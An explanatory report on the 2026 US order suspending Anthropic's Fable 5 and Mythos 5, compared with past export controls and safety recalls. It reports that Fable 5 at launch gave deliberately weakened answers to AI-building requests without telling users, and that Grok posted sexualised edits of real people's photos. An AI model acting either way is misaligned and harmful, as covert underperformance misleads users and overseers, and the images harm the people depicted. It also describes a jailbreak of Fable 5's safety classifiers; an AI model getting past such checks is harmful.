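# Government suspension of one class of AI model while the developer's weaker models stay available

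## What it means to suspend one class of AI model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every user. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

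Anthropic's weaker models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, kept running, as the company had told customers on the first evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The June order was narrower than a vendor-wide restriction, which the government could have chosen and which covers everything a company supplies, whatever each product can do. The order was a suspension, meaning that it stopped access to a product temporarily and allowed access to resume once Anthropic met certain conditions. For people already using Fable 5, it also amounted to a recall, the withdrawal of a product from its existing users.

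### Tiers, weights and hosted access

A tier is a capability level in a developer's range of models. Anthropic has four tiers, with Mythos and Fable sharing the top one and Opus, Sonnet and Haiku below it in that order. Less capable tiers have lower prices. In August 2026, according to the price list in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost $10 on Fable 5, $5 on Opus 5, $2 on Sonnet 5 and $1 on Haiku 4.5. The number after each name is the version, and new versions replace old ones quickly. By December the range was Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

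Anthropic trains the models in every tier for coding, office work and long tasks. According to the company's *Claude models explained*, they differ mainly in how hard a problem each can reliably handle and at what cost. A government that suspends the top tier therefore removes the models that can handle the hardest problems, but some of the same skill remains on sale one tier down.

Customers of every tier get access to a model without getting a copy of it. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and its architecture, the design that determines how those numbers combine. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Some developers publish their weights, and an order to the developer cannot recover copies that other people have already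 downloaded.

Anthropic sells hosted access to its models and does not publish their weights. Users send prompts over the internet to a model running on machines controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and receive its answers. They never see the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this fact as central to the legal dispute. Hosting also made the recall possible. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and within hours nobody could use either model.

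Rozenshtein distinguished three things that a control on a hosted model might cover. A control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, but it would restrict Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including the researchers best placed to fix a security problem. A control on dangerous outputs would cover only some of the model's answers. A control on any access is by far the broadest, and Anthropic described the June order as a control of this kind.

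### One network, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, the trained network that one or more products run on. Anthropic launched both on 9 June, three days before the letter. Developers call them by separate identifiers, but they have the same price and can take in the same amount of text.

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they judge dangerous. If the classifiers detect cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (questioning a model at scale to train a rival on its answers), Fable 5 does not respond. In Anthropic's own applications, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead and the user sees a notice. Programmers who build on the model receive a refusal and can arrange for another Claude model to take over, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable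 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any such hand-off, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and far fewer users. Anthropic first offered it, with the cybersecurity classifiers off, to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend networks and critical software. The company also planned to give a small number of biologists access with the cybersecurity classifiers on and the biological ones off.

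A company can also make one network into different products without using classifiers. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that, at launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to users who asked for help building highly capable AI, without telling them. After developers protested, Anthropic made the model openly refuse these requests or hand them off.

This gives a government a reason to treat the two products together. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is narrow if it unblocks one behaviour and universal if it unblocks a whole class of them. A user with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5, whereas a narrow one might yield only work that cheaper models already do. The June order followed a report of a jailbreak of Fable 5, and the dispute since then has largely been about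 whether that jailbreak is closer to narrow or universal.

Official accounts differ on how many models were suspended. Commerce named two, but six days later members of Congress wrote in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) that the action "concerned a single AI model". Both counts are defensible because the two products used the same network.

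### Five things an order can target

A government worried about a capability can restrict the company, a named model, every model with that capability, a single function, or a group of users. The results differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a developer, Northgate, sells a large, a medium and a small model. Testers discover that the large and medium models can write working attack code for a flaw in hospital file servers, and so can a rival's best model. Northgate's small model can find the flaw but cannot exploit it.

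| Target of the order | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The company | All three Northgate models, including the small one | The rival's model, attack code included |
| A named model, Northgate Large | Northgate Large, for every purpose down to translation | Northgate's medium model and the rival's, attack code included |
| The capability, wherever it occurs | Northgate's large and medium models and the rival's model | Northgate's small model |
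| A single function, writing attack code | Requests for attack code | All the models, for everything else |
| A group of users, here everyone except listed hospitals and security firms | Access for unlisted users to the models the order covers | Full use for the listed organisations |

Only an order against a capability or a function addresses the underlying concern across all models. Controlling a capability requires a test and a threshold, and controlling a function requires filters that work. An order against a company or a named model requires neither. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests how a capability control might work. The department would identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish a control based on them for all developers to read. Filters can separate closely related functions. For example, the classifiers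 on Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, let the model search source code for vulnerabilities but block it from scanning compiled programs, testing a network by breaking into it, or writing exploits.

An order against a group of users depends on the developer knowing who its users are. Commerce's June order barred foreign nationals from using two named models, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so Americans lost access too and the suspension was limited only by model. Two weeks later, the department set a rule about users that Anthropic could apply. Its letter of 26 June, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5. Such organisations are called trusted partners, meaning those a government accepts as early or exempt users of a restricted model.

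### Why a name is a stand-in

Naming a model helps when a government needs to act quickly, because everyone knows what to switch off and nobody has to agree on a test first. On 12 June, the name Mythos 5 was also a fairly good guide to capability, since Anthropic had just advertised the model as having the strongest cybersecurity skills in the world.

The match did not last, because Opus 5 improved at cybersecurity tasks even though Anthropic deliberately kept them out of its training. The improvement was a by-product of the model becoming more capable in general. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it found software flaws about as often as Mythos 5 did on OSS-Fuzz, a test of finding flaws and then exploiting them, but it remained far behind at turning them into attacks. In July, an official would have had to put the two models in the same class if the concern was finding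 flaws, but in separate classes if it was attacks.

By November the order of the tiers had partly reversed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the successor of the suspended model. Opus 5.5 also led by 81.3% to 78.3% on a test of how well a model rediscovers catalogued vulnerabilities. The newest top model, Mythos 5.2, scored higher than either on both tests. Ordinary customers do not get Opus 5.5 without safeguards, but security teams that pass Anthropic's vetting can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos. A rule that covered only models named "Mythos" would have applied to Mythos 5.1 but not to the higher-scoring Opus 5.5.

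The same name can also cover different capabilities. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier trained to block the reported jailbreak, which the 12 June version lacked. Vetted customers of Opus 5 use a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. What a person can do with a model depends on the neural network, the safeguards around it and the permissions on that person's account.

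It is hard to tell from Commerce's letter whether the department was targeting a capability. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the department might be trying to address these models' offensive outputs rather than AI models in general. But Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. An order aimed at the capability itself would have covered those models too. Perhaps officials began with the model they had a report about.

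### Export licences and is-informed letters

The Commerce Department used the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security runs. An export licence requirement under these rules forbids a stated transaction until the government grants the exporter a licence. The June order required a licence for any destination in the world and for foreign nationals inside the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach. Such a requirement is not formally a ban, but needing a licence before serving any foreign user comes close to one for a product with a very large number of users.

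Most export controls are published rules that apply to every exporter. An is-informed letter is a notice by which the Commerce Department tells one company that a stated transaction now needs an export licence. It is private and takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about sales to particular customers in China, and that a public restriction has often followed. The letter controlling Fable 5 was the first to cover every foreign national. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that these powers developed around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another,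 while Fable 5 was a service that people could use at any time.

The June order leaves three questions open. The first is whether precedent supports an order that names two AI models. Governments had restricted part of a product range before, sometimes based on performance and sometimes because of defects. The second is what the law allows, in particular whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. The third is how strong the evidence of danger must be before a government withdraws a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

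## 1990s to 2025: export controls that divided products by performance

Before June 2026, the US government had twice kept the stronger version of an American technology from foreign buyers while allowing them the weaker one, first with encryption software in the 1990s and then with AI chips from 2022. Most of those rules used a numerical limit, such as key length or chip speed, that a manufacturer could check before shipping. The June order contained no such limit, so the two earlier cases help in judging what a limit would have added.

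### Encryption by key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. US export law long treated encryption products as munitions, because foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use them to hide messages from American intelligence. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell encryption to ordinary customers abroad, and officials settled on key length to decide which products could be exported more freely.

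A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Someone who intercepts a message can try every possible key in turn, which is called a brute-force search. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a search for a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long as a search for a 40-bit key. The table gives the time needed to try every key; on average, a search finds the right one halfway through. The slower rate is roughly that of a home computer in 2004, and the faster is that of Deep Crack, a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built in 1998 for about $250,000.

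| Key length | Possible keys | At 1 million keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.7 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,283 years | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

From 1992, companies could export software with 40-bit encryption after a quick review. In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's new rules, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), still allowed 40-bit exports after a quick review, which was seven days for mass-market products.

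A company could also export a 56-bit product, but only if it promised to work on "key recovery", a feature that would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The company had to submit a business plan, and the bureau checked its progress every six months before renewing permission. The concession was due to expire at the end of 1998. Stronger products without key recovery needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decided case by case.

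Clinton also ruled out an argument that Anthropic would make in 2026, that people could get the same thing elsewhere. Export law normally had a procedure for goods that foreign suppliers already sold. Clinton suspended it for encryption, reasoning that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that arguing the point in public could expose classified information.

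The 56-bit limit did not last the two years planned for it. In July 1998, Deep Crack found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the time, companies still had to promise key recovery before they could export products with keys of that length.

The government relaxed its controls in stages, starting with particular customers. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let companies sell products of any key length to banks in listed countries. That December the Bureau dropped the key-recovery plans and added insurers, health organisations and online merchants to the favoured groups. These lists worked much like the list of trusted partners that Commerce drew up for Mythos 5 in June 2026.

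On 14 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption products with any key length to all non-government users, usually after a technical review. Exports to seven countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism remained banned. American companies could also share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review, but the June order included no such exception for Anthropic's staff.

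### The weak editions after 2000

Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, had responded to the limits by making two editions. The American edition encrypted traffic with 128-bit keys, and the international edition used 40-bit keys. The RSA keys, which a browser and a website use to set up a secure connection, were 1,024 bits or more in the American edition and 512 bits in the international one. RSA keys have to be much longer because an attacker breaks them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. The American edition was so much trouble to get that most users in the United States also ended up with the weaker international one.

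After 2000 nobody needed export-grade encryption, but many servers kept supporting it. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening request to one for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then factor the key for about $100 of rented computing time and read the traffic. Two months later another attack, Logjam, exploited a second 512-bit export setting that about 8% of the million most popular websites still supported.

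A rule meant to keep foreign messages readable for American intelligence still left ordinary people's connections open to criminals fifteen years after its repeal. The harm came from the permitted version of the product, a risk people can easily overlook when they focus on the restricted version.

### Bernstein and the limits of official discretion

The encryption controls also faced a First Amendment challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export its source code (the text that programmers write and read), his instructions in English and, at first, his academic paper. Bernstein sued, and on 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

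The majority held that source code can be speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another much as mathematicians use equations. A government that requires a licence before people can speak must limit the discretion of the officials who grant it, and the judges found almost no limits in these rules. Officials could refuse whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". An application that went to the President could go undecided indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal. The rules also allowed Bernstein to export his code in a printed book but not on a floppy disk.

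The government argued that it was controlling the code because of what it does, regardless of the ideas it conveys. Judge Thomas Nelson largely agreed in his dissent. He accepted that academics sometimes communicate through code, but he reasoned that most people who receive encryption code just want to encrypt something, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. He thought Bernstein could challenge the rules as they applied to him but could not have them struck down entirely. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it did not rule on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

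The well-known *Bernstein* opinion is not binding precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. Commerce then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding it. By then, anyone could put freely available source code online after notifying the bureau of the code's web address. That same month, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision stands. Neither court considered remote use of a running program, which the June order restricted.

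The *Bernstein* judges objected to a licensing system with no clear criteria. A key-length limit does not by itself fix that problem, because it only determines which products need a licence. A company whose product exceeds the limit still has to persuade an official to grant one, and in the 1990s officials had no fixed test to apply.

### The Nvidia letter and the chip formula

The AI chip controls began with an is-informed letter on 26 August 2022. In it, the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing that WorldECR quoted in *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022).

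Like the June order, the letter was private and named two products, but it also included a performance test, which the June order lacked. It covered any future Nvidia chip that matched or beat the A100 on both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, as ITPro reported in *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. The test meant that Nvidia could not avoid the restriction by renaming a chip, and it gave the company a fair idea of what it could still sell.

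The government soon softened the effects by letting Nvidia continue developing the H100 and, until 1 March 2023, export what it needed to support American customers of the A100, according to a second filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

Six weeks after the letter, on 7 October 2022, Commerce issued a public rule that applied to every chipmaker. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

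- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.
- The bit length of its operations, multiplied by its speed in trillions of operations a second (TOPS), came to 4,800 or more.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers just reaches the second threshold, since 16 × 300 = 4,800. So does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau told exporters to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. It would presume that most license applications should be denied. The law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The bureau exempted deemed exports, but the June order did not.

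### Chips designed to fit under the line

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992 on the formula, and its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The bureau had evidently set its thresholds to cover this chip. In November 2022 Nvidia released the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing speed as the A100 but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. The licence requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions, so the lower transfer rate exempted the A800.

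For a job that fit on one chip, the A800 was as fast as the A100. The slower link mattered mainly when a developer trained a large model across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Even then, it apparently did not slow training as much as the government intended. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged, without naming a product, that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

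The bureau therefore dropped the transfer rate and kept the processing figure, now called total processing performance. It added performance density, which is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. From 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip fell under the strictest control if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

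The density test stops a buyer from replacing one forbidden chip with several smaller ones. A chip of 300 square millimetres with a total processing performance of 2,000 is far below the 4,800 threshold, but three of them together reach 6,000. Each chip's density is 2,000 ÷ 300, or about 6.7, so the rule still covers it.

The bureau put a middle band just below the strictest category. It covered chips with a performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A company selling one of these chips to China had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

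Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall below the band as well. Its performance figure is 2,368, about 1% below the threshold of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2.

| Chip | Bits × TOPS | Transfer rate (GB a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 × 312 = 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
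| A800 | 16 × 312 = 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
| H20 | 16 × 148 = 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free, until the letter of April 2025 |

The formula measured processing speed, but a growing share of AI work was running finished models, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 read its memory faster than the H100. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion. In July it said that officials had assured it that they would grant licences.

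Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with a published threshold, so it is hard to call the chip a loophole in the usual sense. The government then restricted it by private letter, using criteria that its published rule did not contain. Companies can therefore rely on a published threshold only while officials remain satisfied with it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department tried to extend thresholds from chips to models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Running at their theoretical maximum, 10,000 A100 chips would take about a year to perform that many operations.

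Mayer Brown points out that the rule covered weights and did not mention the models themselves. It would therefore not have restricted ordinary use of hosted models.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. The announcement came almost four months after President Trump returned to office, although Rozenshtein places the rescission immediately after his return. Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement. The government was not applying any published threshold for models when it issued the June 2026 order, so Anthropic had no figure to check Fable 5 against before releasing it.

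### From chips to hosted models

A published performance threshold helps the companies it covers. An engineer can work out from a brochure whether a chip needs a licence, and the answer is the same for AMD as for Nvidia. But such a threshold takes effort to write. The 2022 rule drew 43 public comments on 78 topics, and the bureau had to rewrite its technical notes because companies had found several ways to calculate TOPS. Advance notice also helps the buyers a control is meant to restrict. The bureau defended its speed in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That risk is a good reason to begin with a letter, but a much weaker reason never to follow it with a rule.

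An equivalent number for a model is harder to find. A chip's speed is largely fixed at the factory, but Anthropic can change what Fable 5 will do by retraining a classifier. Training compute is measurable, but it reveals little about whether a model can write a working attack, and it is the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they share an underlying model. A cybersecurity test score would measure something closer to what worries the government. But developers could tune their models to score just below the limit, much as Nvidia did with the H20, and a model can also pick up a skill that its developer was trying to leave out, as Opus 5 did with cybersecurity.

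Export rules also assume that something crosses a border. By 2023, Commerce could see that this assumption was weakening. Chinese companies were using controlled chips in data centres outside China, and the bureau asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules for checking their customers' identities. People can get results from a remotely rented chip or a hosted model without possessing either.

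The biggest practical difference is that the June order cut off existing users, while encryption and chip controls mostly governed future shipments. The 1996 encryption rule even protected existing foreign customers by letting companies keep supporting their 56-bit products after the concession expired and sell those customers more copies under licence. An order that cuts off existing users does more harm if it is mistaken, but it also makes a dangerous product easier to withdraw, whereas nobody could recall the export-grade software of the 1990s.

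## 2019 to January 2026: safety orders against one variant or one function

Aviation and road-safety regulators often withdraw products already in use, which export officials rarely do, and they usually leave the manufacturer's other products alone. They also publish their reasons, so readers can compare how much each regulator knew when it acted and what it asked for before lifting the order.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

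On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded two variants of the Boeing 737, the 737-8 and 737-9, which it calls the 737 MAX series. Older 737s kept flying. Two 737-8s had crashed within five months, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

American law lets the FAA issue an order with immediate effect when its Administrator decides there is an emergency "related to safety in air commerce". The agency does not have to know the cause, and it did not know what had caused the two crashes when it issued *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). The acting Administrator cited new information from the Ethiopian wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and better satellite data on its flight path. The crashes looked similar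 enough to justify investigating "the possibility of a shared cause".

The FAA was slow to act despite this low threshold. EASA, the European Union's regulator, had suspended flights the previous evening (*Suspension of Flight Operations*, 2019), and dozens of other countries had also acted. Until it acted, the FAA had kept reaffirming that the aircraft was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

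The FAA grounded the 737-9, although none had crashed, because its design was nearly identical to that of the 737-8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are more alike than the two aircraft because they share one underlying model.

The order allowed aircraft already in the air to finish their flights, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, maintenance and testing. The FAA could also issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes. Anyone with a substantial interest in the grounding had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

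The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA traced the danger to a piece of flight-control software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when the aircraft is flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS could act on a reading from one sensor, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down again and again. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software with these limits:

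- MCAS activates only if both sensors call for it.
- If the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS acts once per event, and never so strongly that the pilot cannot counter it with the control column alone.

Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight with each aircraft. Pilots needed new simulator training. Experts from the Air Force, NASA and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original certification reviewed the redesign. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union helped evaluate the procedures and training.

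The FAA received about 230 submissions when it asked for public comment. Some people, including families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, fundamentally objected to MCAS, and several commenters wanted Boeing to remove it. The FAA replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, so it was acceptable for the system to switch itself off after a fault. The agency lifted the order on 18 November 2020 in its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), but each existing American aircraft stayed on the ground until its owner had made the changes.

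### The 737-9 door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order that sets out what owners must do before an aircraft can fly again. It applied only to 737-9s with a plug in the middle of the cabin, of which 144 were on the US register. A 737-9 with a working door in the same place could keep flying, as could every 737-8.

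To issue such a directive, the FAA must find an "unsafe condition" that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design, the approved design that all aircraft of a type share. The FAA made this finding after one incident. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) explains that the agency skipped advance notice and public comment because losing a door plug could injure people or make the pilots lose control of the airplane.

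Aircraft could return to service only after an inspection, which the FAA expected to take up to eight hours and cost up to $680 per aircraft, plus any repairs. Alaska had already cleared 18 of its 65 aircraft because of recent heavy maintenance, according to Flightradar24's timeline. The directive required an FAA-approved method, so an airline's own judgement was not sufficient. The first inspected aircraft carried passengers again on 26 January, three weeks after the accident.

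An older variant, the 737-900ER, had an identical door plug, and some airlines that checked theirs reported issues with the bolts. The FAA encouraged operators to inspect the plugs but did not require it, and the aircraft stayed in service, according to ch-aviation. The FAA therefore acted only against the variant that had failed, despite its detailed knowledge of the shared part. This gives some support to the June order, which also left comparable products alone. But the FAA did warn 737-900ER operators, and it said in its safety alert that it was still evaluating data and would decide whether to do more.

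### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's January 2022 recall removed one function from 53,822 cars running Full Self-Driving (Beta), an early version of its driver-assistance software, and left everything else working. The function, which drivers could turn on in the settings, let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

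The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires a recall when a vehicle has a defect related to motor vehicle safety, which the Act defines in terms of unreasonable risk of accidents. A recall can therefore be required before any crash has happened. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists no known collisions, injuries or deaths in the 15 months since the function's release. It estimates that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, because the function was working as Tesla had designed it.

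The recall was formally voluntary. Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, on 10 and 19 January and decided on the recall on 20 January. The remedy was an over-the-air software update starting in early February. Tesla planned to post letters to owners by 28 March, by which time many cars would already have the update. Owners could keep driving in the meantime. Tesla planned to keep the function disabled in all later releases, so there were no conditions for restoring it.

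Removing the function did not fix the software's behaviour at junctions. In February 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving (Beta). Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and, once again, failing to come to a complete stop. A manufacturer can delete a setting quickly, but the rest of the system may still produce the same behaviour.

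### Cruise's driverless permits

California regulated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, through separate permits for commercial service, testing without a driver and testing with a safety driver. On 24 October 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the commercial and driverless-testing permits. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), and the suspension did not affect its rival Waymo.

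Three weeks earlier, a car had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked hard but ran over her. After stopping, it tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two reasons for suspending the commercial permit: the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation", and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended at the first stop. The officials learned of the later movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

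The vehicle was operating under the commercial permit, so the DMV needed a further argument to stop driverless tests. In its separate testing order, the California DMV (2023) reasoned that the test vehicles might respond just as badly, and that running them before it could judge their safety posed an "unreasonable risk to the public". Driving under the remaining permit was less dangerous because a safety driver could take over, even though the cars used related technology. This resembles letting vetted organisations keep a restricted model, since the product stays in use where somebody can limit the harm.

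Both suspensions took effect immediately. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the commercial permit and 60 days on the testing permit, but a request would not pause either order. The DMV set no end date. It required Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, but did not specify in the orders what tests the cars would have to pass.

Cruise brought manually driven mapping vehicles back to the Bay Area in September 2024 and planned supervised tests with up to five autonomous ones (Hope, 2024, *Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Return to the Bay Area*). Three months later, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. A temporary order can last longer than a company is willing to pay for a return, though GM's stated reason was the time and money needed to expand.

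### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, took a much broader approach to ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through the service. Its inquiry began after press reports that a technical fault on 20 March had exposed users' personal data and chat queries, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

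The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets an authority limit or ban data processing. It did not have to show physical danger or the kind of emergency the FAA needs. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had failed to tell people how it used their data, lacked a proper legal basis for training on that data, gave out inaccurate personal information and did not check users' ages. These faults applied whichever model answered a question, so suspending only OpenAI's best model would not have addressed them.

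The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain itself. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy. Location is easier to check than nationality, so the block did not spread to the rest of the world. Some users in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* reported that they could still use the company's API and Microsoft's Bing, but a few forum posts are weak evidence of how far the block reached.

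The authority met OpenAI's managers on 5 April and published its terms six days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its use of data for training, give people ways to object and to correct or erase false information, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and ask users in Italy their age. A public information campaign was due by 15 May and a plan for age verification by 31 May.

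ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after 29 days. OpenAI had added information for users and non-users across Europe, and in some cases beyond, according to the regulator's statement in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). There were more problems with the measures due later. When the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, it alleged, among other things, that the company had not carried out the required campaign, as the Tribunale di Roma (2026) records. The court annulled the fine in March 2026, on a procedural point according to PPC Land, and that ruling did not concern the 2023 suspension. A regulator has the most leverage before the service returns, so the most important conditions should probably be due before then.

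### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also works inside the social network X. From late December 2025, many users asked Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results publicly. Governments objected to the same function but chose different targets.

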